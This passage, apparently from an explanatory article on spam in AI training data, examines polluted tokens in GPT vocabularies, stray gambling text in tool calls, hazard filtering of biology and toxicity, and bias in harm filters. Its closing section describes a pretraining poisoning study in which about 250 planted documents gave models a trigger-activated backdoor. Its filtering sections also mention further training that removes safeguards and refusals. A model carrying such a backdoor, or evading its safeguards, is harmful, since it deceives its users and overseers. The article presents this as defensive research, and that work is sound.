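Labeling the soil chemistry page with its full host name would group it with the several thousand other spam pages on the hijacked subdomain, and the model could learn that they are alike. But that label would also cover any pages the old project published before the hijack, unless the builder added a date. Labeling the page with the university's main domain, or as a "paper", would group it with genuine research.

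All these labels also describe the whole page, when only part of it is spam. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which a language model comments on each document's quality and the new model trains on the comments together with the text. The language model could comment that the first 300 words are a sound abstract and the rest is spam. But a model able to write that comment could also mark where the spam starts, and deleting the spam would usually be simpler.

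## Looking for spam in a model's vocabulary and output

Most developers keep their training text private, but many publish the vocabulary their model uses. Spam phrases in a vocabulary are evidence of spam in the text used to build it, and users have seen some of the same phrases in models' output. Neither proves that a model was trained on spam, because developers may build the vocabulary from different text than they train the model on, and strange output can have other causes.

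### How a phrase becomes a token

Many vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes, counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this, with the new token included in the count, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens.

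A long phrase becomes a token only if each merge that builds it joins the pair that is most frequent in the whole sample at that point. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains the five-character Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, along with three shorter parts of the name. The algorithm apparently merged the second and third characters, then added the fourth, the fifth and finally the first.

BPE programs normally split text at spaces first and merge only within the pieces. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an entire slogan can become one token, while an English phrase like "free casino bonus" normally can't. This is why most of the evidence on polluted tokens comes from Chinese. Varied spam leaves little trace in the vocabulary in any language. The Slovak content farm recombined its fragments at random, so it might add few odd-looking tokens.

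### Vocabulary text is not always training text

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, researchers noticed that more than 90 of its 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes a news report of this finding and then wrongly concludes that spam phrases account for 90% of the language used to train the model. Dominik Lukes objected in the comments that the text used to build a vocabulary is not the text used to train the model. The 100 longest tokens are also a poor sample of either text because, as another commenter pointed out, spammers often repeat long phrases.

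If a developer builds the vocabulary first and cleans the training text afterwards, the spam tokens remain but the model rarely or never trains on them. Researchers call these under-trained tokens. The best-known example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", looked like a username and made some early GPT models behave strangely.

Some of GPT-4o's tokens may come from spam on respectable sites. A report in the AI Incident Database says Google had indexed a search page on a US National Institutes of Health website that contained the name of a Chinese-language porn site. The same name appeared in at least five GPT-4o tokens. This looks like the reflected search spam described earlier, though nobody has shown that this page was in OpenAI's data.

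### The survey of polluted Chinese tokens

The most thorough study is *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They define a polluted Chinese token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and sort such tokens into five kinds: adult content, online gambling, unofficial online games, online video, and anomalous phrases such as "leave something for the master".

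Twelve native speakers labelled GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. Some tokens look innocent, such as "green grass", which is the name of a pornographic app. In unclear cases, the labellers were therefore told to search Google for the exact phrase and label it as adult or gambling content if at least three of the top five results were. The researchers then fine-tuned a Chinese language model on the labels, gave it the top ten search results for each token, and used it to check eight other vocabularies. In total, 23 models use these nine vocabularies.

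| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens with at least three Chinese characters | Share of all such tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3 and o4-mini | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

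In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that more than 23% of GPT's long Chinese tokens are pornographic or gambling terms, but in the table those two kinds alone make up 40.9% (678 tokens). The abstract's figure matches a larger set of 3,920 labelled tokens, of which 912 (23.3%) were polluted in any of the five ways. That set probably includes two-character tokens, which the labelling tool also covered.

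The gap between GPT-4o and the rest is probably wider than the table shows, because many of the tokens the detector flagged in other vocabularies are ordinary Chinese. It flagged "sexual disease" in GLM4's vocabulary as adult content and "Honor of Kings", a popular mobile game, as an unofficial game. The only token it flagged in Gemma's vocabulary means "of game". Word lists make the same kinds of error on medical pages. Llama 3's 5.77% looks high because its vocabulary has only about 100 long Chinese tokens, though two of the six flagged are the names of gambling businesses.

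### What models do with these tokens

The team also asked ten OpenAI models to explain and repeat polluted tokens and normal ones. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the explanations, and a repetition counted only if every character matched. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
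|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful control because its older, clean vocabulary splits each spam phrase into several common pieces. It repeated every phrase perfectly, so the newer models' failure to repeat them comes from the tokens and not the subject. The tokens only partly account for the newer models' trouble explaining the phrases. GPT-4 Turbo also lost 14 points on that task, which suggests that some of the phrases are obscure.

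When the newer models failed, they often produced unrelated text, sometimes including other polluted phrases. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model learned to associate these phrases because they occurred together in pretraining, and that the phrases were missing from the later stages that teach a model to answer questions. They support this with one example page and did not test it by training a model.

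### A news page with gambling text at both ends

The clearest documented example of a page that mixes spam with normal text is an October 2019 page from a Chinese news site in the mC4 corpus. Most of the page is normal, but gambling phrases fill its beginning and end. The name of one lottery game appears 67 times.

Unlike the invented soil chemistry page, this one has spam before the genuine text as well as after it, so the gambling terms could affect how a model predicts the article. An auditor who saw only the opening would probably notice the spam and miss the article. A line-level cleaner would have to remove spam from both ends of the page.

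This is a single page that the researchers picked, and they did not count how many others in mC4 are like it.

### From a token's number to a share of the text

BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so a low number generally means a frequent token. Zipf's law, a rough pattern in natural language, holds that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The researchers used this to estimate how often a token of a given number occurs. For a token with number *i*, they fitted

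frequency = *A* × *i*^*b*,

where *A* and *b* come from corpora in which they could count the tokens directly. If *b* were −1, token 20,000 would be ten times as frequent as token 200,000. Real tokens scatter widely around any such line, so the team fitted three. About 1% of tokens fall below the lowest line, half below the middle one and 99.9% below the highest.

The team checked whether lines fitted on one corpus held for another. In most pairings, at least 96% of the polluted tokens fell between the outer lines. For Dolma, only 60 to 69% fell between the lines fitted on the other three corpora. Even the high percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the outer lines are deliberately set far enough apart to include nearly every token.

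To estimate the polluted share of mC4's Chinese text, the researchers built a vocabulary from a sample of it, labeled the tokens with their detector, and multiplied each token's estimated frequency by its length. They then divided the total for polluted tokens by the total for all Chinese tokens, which gave 3.13%. This was higher than the 2.14% they found when they verified the tokens in mC4 itself. The estimates for individual kinds of pollution were less reliable.

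The 2 to 3% figure is a better guide to how much of mC4's Chinese text is spam than the 25.41% from the 2026 audit described earlier, which left out short tokens. The lower figure still measures phrases rather than pages, so the news page's article would count as clean text, which is a sensible way to treat a mixed page.

### How much spam was behind GPT-4o's vocabulary

The researchers then applied the method to the actress's name, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. They estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the text. On Common Crawl pages that contain the name, it makes up about 0.017% of the text (a figure implied by their result), so the share of such pages would be

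0.000085% ÷ 0.017% = 0.5%.

To check the estimate, the researchers mixed pages of this kind into the Pile, another open corpus, at a share of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary from the result. The name became token 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary, while larger and smaller shares gave clearly different token numbers. A 0.5% share could therefore produce the token, but OpenAI's text may differ from the Pile in ways that would change the estimate. The estimate also applies to the text used to build the vocabulary, though the study presents it as a figure for GPT-4o's training data.

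The study also claims that the pornographic actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common polite word for "hello". The greeting is token 188,633, and the name's token number is so close to this that the formula gives almost the same frequency for both. The factor of 2.6 seems to come from weighting by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

### What the weights of gpt-oss reveal

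A model's vocabulary alone can't show whether the model trained on the spam tokens in it, but the model's weights (its internal numbers) can help. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which uses nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5.

An independent analysis published that September measured the size of the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and its size is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers. About 936 tokens had embeddings with a size of only about 2, probably because they never occurred in training. Common English tokens such as "code" had sizes above 200. Many Chinese gambling and pornography phrases also had sizes around 200, among the highest for non-English tokens, which suggests that the model had trained on them.

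However, size is an indirect sign, because it also depends on whether the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, and on training settings such as how strongly the training algorithm shrinks numbers that it isn't otherwise changing.

The analysis therefore tested the models more directly by having GPT-5 and gpt-oss translate the Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings, four times each. GPT-5 got 18 of the 49 listed phrases right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, was always right. A model has no direct access to the characters inside a single token, so it is unlikely to translate one reliably unless the token appeared in its training data.

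But a phrase in the training text need not have come from a spam page. The model tended to give more correct answers about phrases with more search results on GitHub, where programmers share code (a rank correlation of 0.448). Some GitHub projects containing these phrases are spam, while others are blocklists for content moderation. People have also posted lists of GPT-4o's strangest tokens there since 2024. So the test is good evidence that the training text included some of the phrases, but weak evidence about how much spam it contained.

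### Gambling phrases in tool calls

In 2026, developers began to report Chinese gambling phrases in the output of GPT-5-series models. Most of these user reports come from OpenAI's public forum, and they don't show how often the problem occurs. They typically involve a tool call, a specially formatted request that the model writes to make other software do something, such as edit a file. In the faulty cases, the request appears as visible text with unrelated phrases in it, and the tool often doesn't run.

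In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 found lottery and pornography phrases in messages and code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another user in the thread posted a log from February 20, 2026, in which GPT-5.3-Codex finished a normal answer in Japanese and then added a failed tool call containing a lottery phrase. A third user, running GPT-5.2, got a stream of gambling brands followed by the name of the tool, repeated until the user restarted the server.

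Users have continued to report similar problems with newer models. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes a GPT-5.4 system that printed lottery slogans instead of updating insurance records. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, the phrases appear after the otherwise normal results of scheduled tasks. Users were still discussing a gambling phrase in an automatically generated chat title in late November 2026.

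OpenAI did not give a cause in its replies in the main thread. Its support account wrote that it could "definitely see the Chinese characters" in the log and asked whether other models produced them too. A later poster, apparently also from OpenAI, asked for the IDs of affected requests.

### Why a model might write them

The vocabulary makes this error much more visible because a whole slogan can be one token. A model can then print all of it after a single bad choice, while a model with GPT-4's vocabulary would have to make several bad choices in a row. But the vocabulary can't be the whole cause. *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens* reports that the problem never appeared with GPT-4.1, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-5.2.

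A model may produce these tokens partly because they rarely appeared in its later training, so it had few chances to learn when not to use them. If the phrases occurred together in pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, that would also explain why one gambling term often leads to a string of others. Neither point explains why tool calls would trigger this output.

Output constraints might make a model more likely to produce spam. Software that runs a model can block tokens that don't fit a required format, so the model has to choose from the rest. Suppose a model gives a 99.98% probability to starting a tool call and 0.01% to a gambling phrase. If the software blocks the call, only 0.02% of the probability is left, and the gambling phrase has a 50% chance.

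There are some hints that this happens. The user with the endless stream also posted *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, which reports that the problem stopped after two settings were removed. One of them had limited the model to zero tool calls, although its instructions required one. In the first user's log, "Commentary" appears just before the name of a tool, and the Telugu word for "comment" with the English ending "-ary" appears in a similar position further on. The Japanese user's log has the Armenian word for "commentary" in a similar position. A model that could not write the expected English word might well choose a foreign equivalent, though this is an inference from two logs.

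The GPT-5.2 report from January fits less well. The user described the tools in ordinary instructions and mentioned no setting that blocked calls, though OpenAI's servers may apply constraints that users can't see. The user also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step. The stray phrases were therefore probably the model's top choice among the tokens available, rather than a result of random sampling.

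Some users blame long conversations, but the input in the Japanese user's log was about 37,500 tokens, only 15% of the stated limit. Others suspect hacking or hidden advertising but offer no evidence. Later training can also cause strange habits without web spam. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*, OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to rewards given during training. That was a habit of style, though, and it seems unlikely that anyone rewarded lottery slogans.

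### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Models can also learn nonsense phrases from scholarly text. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen papers, although no such technique exists. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Alexander Magazinov, who investigates suspicious papers, traced it to a scanned article from 1959. The article has two columns, with "vegetative" directly across from "electron microscopy", so software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

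The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may also have come from a translation error. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, note that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in 2017 and 2019. Both errors may have contributed.

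Snoswell and colleagues had models continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently wrote the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. In a published example from GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase. The team compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source of the phrase.

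The tests show that models had learned the phrase, but they are weaker evidence of where it came from. GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2 and BERT, so it would remember more rare phrases from any source. A passage from the original article is a strong prompt for the error. The results don't show how often a model would use the phrase in a new paper, or how many published papers got it from a model.

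No later test seems to have been published, and a new one would be harder to interpret because the web now has many articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense. A filter that deleted every page containing the phrase would also delete those articles. Publishers have not agreed on how to treat the phrase. Springer Nature retracted one paper that used it, while Elsevier first defended its use in another and later issued a correction.

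Unlike the gambling slogans, this phrase is made of ordinary English words, so searching a vocabulary would never find it. Someone has to suspect the phrase and then test for it.

### Checks for an open model

Anyone with some programming experience can run most of these checks on a model whose weights are public:

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the vocabulary by length and read the longest tokens in each language | Phrases that were common in the text behind the vocabulary | Whether the model trained on that text |
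| Estimate frequency from a token's number | Roughly how common a phrase was | The exact share, especially if the corpus was unusual |
| Compare the sizes of embeddings | Tokens that training treated differently from most | The reason for the difference |
| Ask the model to repeat and explain suspect tokens | Whether it learned them | Whether it learned them from spam, blocklists or news |
| Give it the start of a passage and read the probabilities of what follows | Whether it learned a particular phrase or pattern | Which pages taught it |

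Each check needs a control. The controls for the fourth check are normal tokens of similar length and a model with a different vocabulary. GPT-4 Turbo served as that model. The second check works only if the developer built the vocabulary in a single run. Qwen's developers added Chinese words to an existing OpenAI vocabulary, and GLM4's developers merged separate vocabularies, so the token numbers in these models don't form a single ranking by frequency.

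The last check is the most useful for pages like the soil chemistry example. A tester could give a model several thousand clean abstracts and measure the probability of adult or gambling terms immediately after the final sentence. If one abstract in 10,000 had such terms after it in training, a model that had learned the pattern exactly would give them a probability of about 0.01%. A person reading sample outputs would see these terms only about once in 10,000 samples, so a tester could detect the pattern much sooner by measuring probabilities. Running the same test on news articles could show whether the model links spam with abstracts or tends to write spam in general. The test should use a model that has had only pretraining, since later training could hide the pattern. If the training corpus is also public, the tester can search it for abstracts followed by the same terms to find the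 pages the model could have learned from.

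## Checking safety-relevant knowledge

To make a model safer, a filter should keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text, keep in knowledge that helps the model recognise harm, and keep out false or planted text. Each aim needs its own test, and the aims can conflict. For example, dropping all biology is the surest way to keep out biology that could help someone build a weapon, but it also removes what a model needs to answer a question about vaccines.

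### Filtering out hazardous biology

The most detailed public test of the first aim comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were English web text from DCLM, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific papers and instructions. Their filter has two stages:

1. **A word list.** A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, which gave a final list of 6,178 terms. A page with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus with no further checks. About 92% of web pages pass in this way.
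2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scores the pages that the list caught. It reads long documents in chunks, and a single chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every page the list catches. A weaker version does the same for the web text but uses both the list and the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens. Models given filtered text trained on some of it more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

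| Filter | Documents removed, main and final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless enough to publish. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so the team removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models have to judge each answer without seeing the others, they score about as well as guessing (25%). They do better on multiple choice, possibly because some clues remain in the options.

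General ability hardly changed, though standard tests could miss a loss in a narrow subject. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which scores varied a lot between filters. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The word list also removes a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

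The harmless share is probably even higher on the open web, where hazardous text is much rarer. The team set the classifier's threshold very low, at about .01. In another run, which used both stages on the web text and a threshold of .5, the filter removed only 0.94% of web pages, compared with 8.42% for the list alone. At that threshold, the classifier classified about eight in nine of the pages the list caught as harmless. The list's terms include "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

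### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, which is the main reason to filter data before training instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training have usually been enough to undo safeguards added after the initial training. They further trained their own models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added later.

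The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The contrast was even clearer after further training on harmless Wikipedia articles, when the circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working but the filtered models knew no more hazardous biology than before. The filtered models had apparently never learned this material, whereas a safeguard can hide knowledge that is still in the model.

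O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Someone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They argue that good training text would be harder to obtain, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. How much protection this gives against a well-funded group is unknown.

The filter also has no effect on text supplied in the prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover some of the missing knowledge from any copy of an abstract still online, including a spammer's copy, though a person with the same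 search tool could read the abstract without the model's help.

### Smaller effects at OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for gpt-oss, reusing GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports this but gives no figures for what the filter removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets.

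Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved these datasets. After further training to stop both models refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it sounds. The two models differ in other ways, and the comparison mainly tests the halving, since o4-mini may have had a hazard filter too. Halving is also much milder than trying to remove every mention, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Going by the frequency thresholds Gu and colleagues found, a large model could lose half the mentions of most facts and still learn them.

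Wallace and colleagues also estimated what a well-equipped attacker could achieve with gpt-oss. They trained it further on biology tasks and web browsing. It improved, but scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the biology tests and below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI took this as support for releasing the weights.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried removing cyberattack material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the new model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

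It is unclear whether any of the removed material was web text. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says the model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so Moonshot may have removed practice tasks instead of scraped pages. The small effect is also plausible because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which the company wanted to keep, while many WMDP-Bio questions test particular facts.

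### Mirrored copies and mixed pages

None of these developers reports testing a hazard filter on mirrored or mixed pages, so the effects of such pages are inferred from how the filters work.

Mirrored copies weaken any filter that relies on web addresses. If a dataset builder excluded a journal or database known for hazardous papers, copies on other sites would stay in the corpus, just as copied abstracts stay after arXiv is blocked. A copy on a hijacked university subdomain might even appear to come from a trustworthy source.

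A filter that checks a page's text avoids this problem because the words are the same at every address. But if it misses one exact copy of a paper, it will miss them all. Even if its mistakes were independent, a recall of 98% would leave one page in 50, so a finding that appears on several hundred pages would still be in the training text a few times. A few leftover copies are much less dangerous than hundreds, because rarely repeated facts are hard for a model to learn.

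The word-list filter used by O'Brien and colleagues counts terms, so adding spam to a hazardous abstract cannot lower the count. A classifier's score is less predictable because the surrounding text affects it. Reading documents in chunks helps with long papers, but a page as short as the soil chemistry example could fit in one chunk, spam included. With the very low threshold, the filter can still remove a hazardous page if spam makes its score much lower, but it also removes more good text.

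Builders can reduce the risk by trimming spam before they run the hazard filter and by scoring passages separately. They can also measure the risk on pages already in the crawl by taking the abstracts of papers the filter removes and searching for copies with the containment measure described earlier. The share of these copies that passed the filter shows how often it misses real ones. Ordinary spam filters would also remove some of these pages, so builders should count the copies that remain in the finished corpus.

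Spam could also cause the strong filter to remove harmless science. Pages selling medicines often name diseases and drugs, and the filter drops any page with at least two terms on its list, along with any good abstract on that page.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

The second aim, keeping what a model needs to recognise harm, is harder to test because removing harmful text sometimes makes the finished model worse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 text plus posts from the forum 4chan. They varied the 4chan share from zero to 25% and kept the amount of C4 text the same, so a worse result could not come from having less clean text.

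They then had each model continue 3,000 passages from the ToxiGen collection, and an automatic tool rated the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table shows these ratings, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
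| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it writes to push it away from a direction associated with toxic text. The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before any correction, but less toxic after each of these corrections. Weak steering of the 4chan model also worked better than strong steering of the C4-only model, and did much less damage to its predictions. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity score in the table but raised the loss to 3.23.

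The benefit for steering peaked when 4chan posts made up around 10% of the training data. The model trained on 4chan posts also seemed more resistant to prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, these prompts worked 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the C4 model. Each figure is based on 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other, where 0 means none and 1 means that the two lie along the same line. For *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the most entangled concept must have an overlap of at least

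√((*N* − *M*) ÷ ((*N* − 1) × *M*)).

With 12 directions in 4 dimensions, as in their small demonstration, this is about 0.43. A rare pattern there was more entangled than the others, but became less so as it appeared more often in the training data. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text can't suppress it without disturbing other concepts. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text somewhat more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts than from that of a model trained without them.

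These were small models trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens, twice for each mixture, and all the added toxic text came from one forum. The results are a reason to test toxicity filters on the finished model as well as the pretrained one. They give little reason to keep adult keyword lists, because such a list shows only which words occur together, without the context a 4chan post gives about who is insulting whom and how.

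### Facts and habits

Maini and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). According to O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on text filtered for harmful content, and later trained to behave safely, were sometimes easier to attack with adversarial prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of a filtered model from that project, the models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of harmful answers still worked on them.

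O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this result differs from that of *Deep Ignorance* because filtering affects knowledge and propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) differently. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. Removing the worst examples may therefore leave the tendency in place while removing what the model needed to recognise it.

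This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would filter facts and toxic text separately from the same corpus, then try the same attacks on each resulting model. Until then, a reasonable approach is to filter narrowly defined hazardous knowledge strictly and be more careful about removing offensive text in general.

Filtering hazardous text out of training data does not have to ruin useful knowledge in nearby subjects. The larger gpt-oss model was trained with such a filter, and OpenAI reports that it scores 57.6% on HealthBench, a test based on realistic conversations about health, compared with 59.8% for o3 and 50.1% for o4-mini. Without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison, it is unknown how much the filter lowered its score, if at all.

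### Who disappears from the text

Filters for harmful text can also remove text about the people such text tends to target. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent ones usually reveal little about their harm filters. It also found few attempts to protect the representation of groups that face discrimination.

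They then ran seven filters on English pages from an August 2024 crawl. In each of five samples, they found about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
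|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mainly about sex | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| fastText classifier for hate speech | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters increase the under-representation of vulnerable groups, especially women. The evidence is good for women but mixed for people of post-colonial origin, because the word list removed fewer mentions of them than of Western people of the same gender.

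No single harm filter changes women's overall share of the mentions much. Women account for 21.5% before filtering and 21.2% after the word list is applied. The quality filter based on Reddit links has a much larger effect in the other direction, raising their share to 24.7%. But some groups lose more than these overall figures show. Among the Western women whom the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, although it was not among the most common before filtering. Some of those mentions may come from spam pages that list performers' names, which would be little loss, but others may come from news or biographies. The counts do not separate the two.

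The method also covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list disproportionately removes pages that minority communities write about themselves, and the method can't measure the effect of that. Losing those pages is unfair, and it is also a safety problem, because a model trained mainly on outsiders' descriptions of a group may be worse at telling an insult from ordinary talk within the group.

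Quality filters can't replace harm filters, because fluent abuse, like fluent spam, can resemble good writing. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences with named people but 69% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful, so the share flagged as harmful rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia filter kept at least 90% of the flagged sentences.

### A few hundred planted documents

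The third aim is to keep out text planted to change a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published pretraining experiment on this, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to make them write gibberish only when the prompt contained a chosen phrase, called the trigger. A behaviour that depends on a trigger in this way is called a backdoor.

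Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need to plant more documents to target them. Souly and colleagues instead planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training data, whatever the model's size. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

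The study measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and 250 documents produced rises of more than 200. For the largest model, these documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An earlier study assumed that attackers control 0.1% of the training data, which here would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

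A second set of experiments used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The team continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the proportion of planted text. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, even after increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

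These results show that planted documents can do harm even when they make up a small share of the training text, but they don't show that someone could do this to a real product. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and the earlier work they cite on this is inconclusive.

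Graf and colleagues partly addressed this gap by testing planted comments. Some passed real filters but lost most of their effect in later training. The comments had no trigger, so a backdoor that uses one might last longer.

### Why ordinary spam is different

Like the soil chemistry page, each planted document began with genuine text and ended with junk. The important difference is that the planted documents had a trigger phrase between the two. This phrase was always followed by the same kind of junk and rarely or never appeared anywhere else.

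A simple calculation shows why this matters. A model learns roughly how often one kind of text follows another:

probability of junk ≈ documents where junk follows ÷ all documents with the same opening.

If 250 documents contain the trigger and junk follows it every time, the result is 250 ÷ 250, or 1. Adding billions of clean documents without the trigger changes nothing. If adult keywords follow 250 scientific abstracts in a corpus with 2.5 million abstracts, the result is 250 ÷ 2,500,000, or 0.01%, and doubling the number of clean abstracts halves it. So the total number of documents matters for a trigger, while the proportion matters for ordinary spam. (This is a simplification, and it doesn't explain why 100 documents were too few.)

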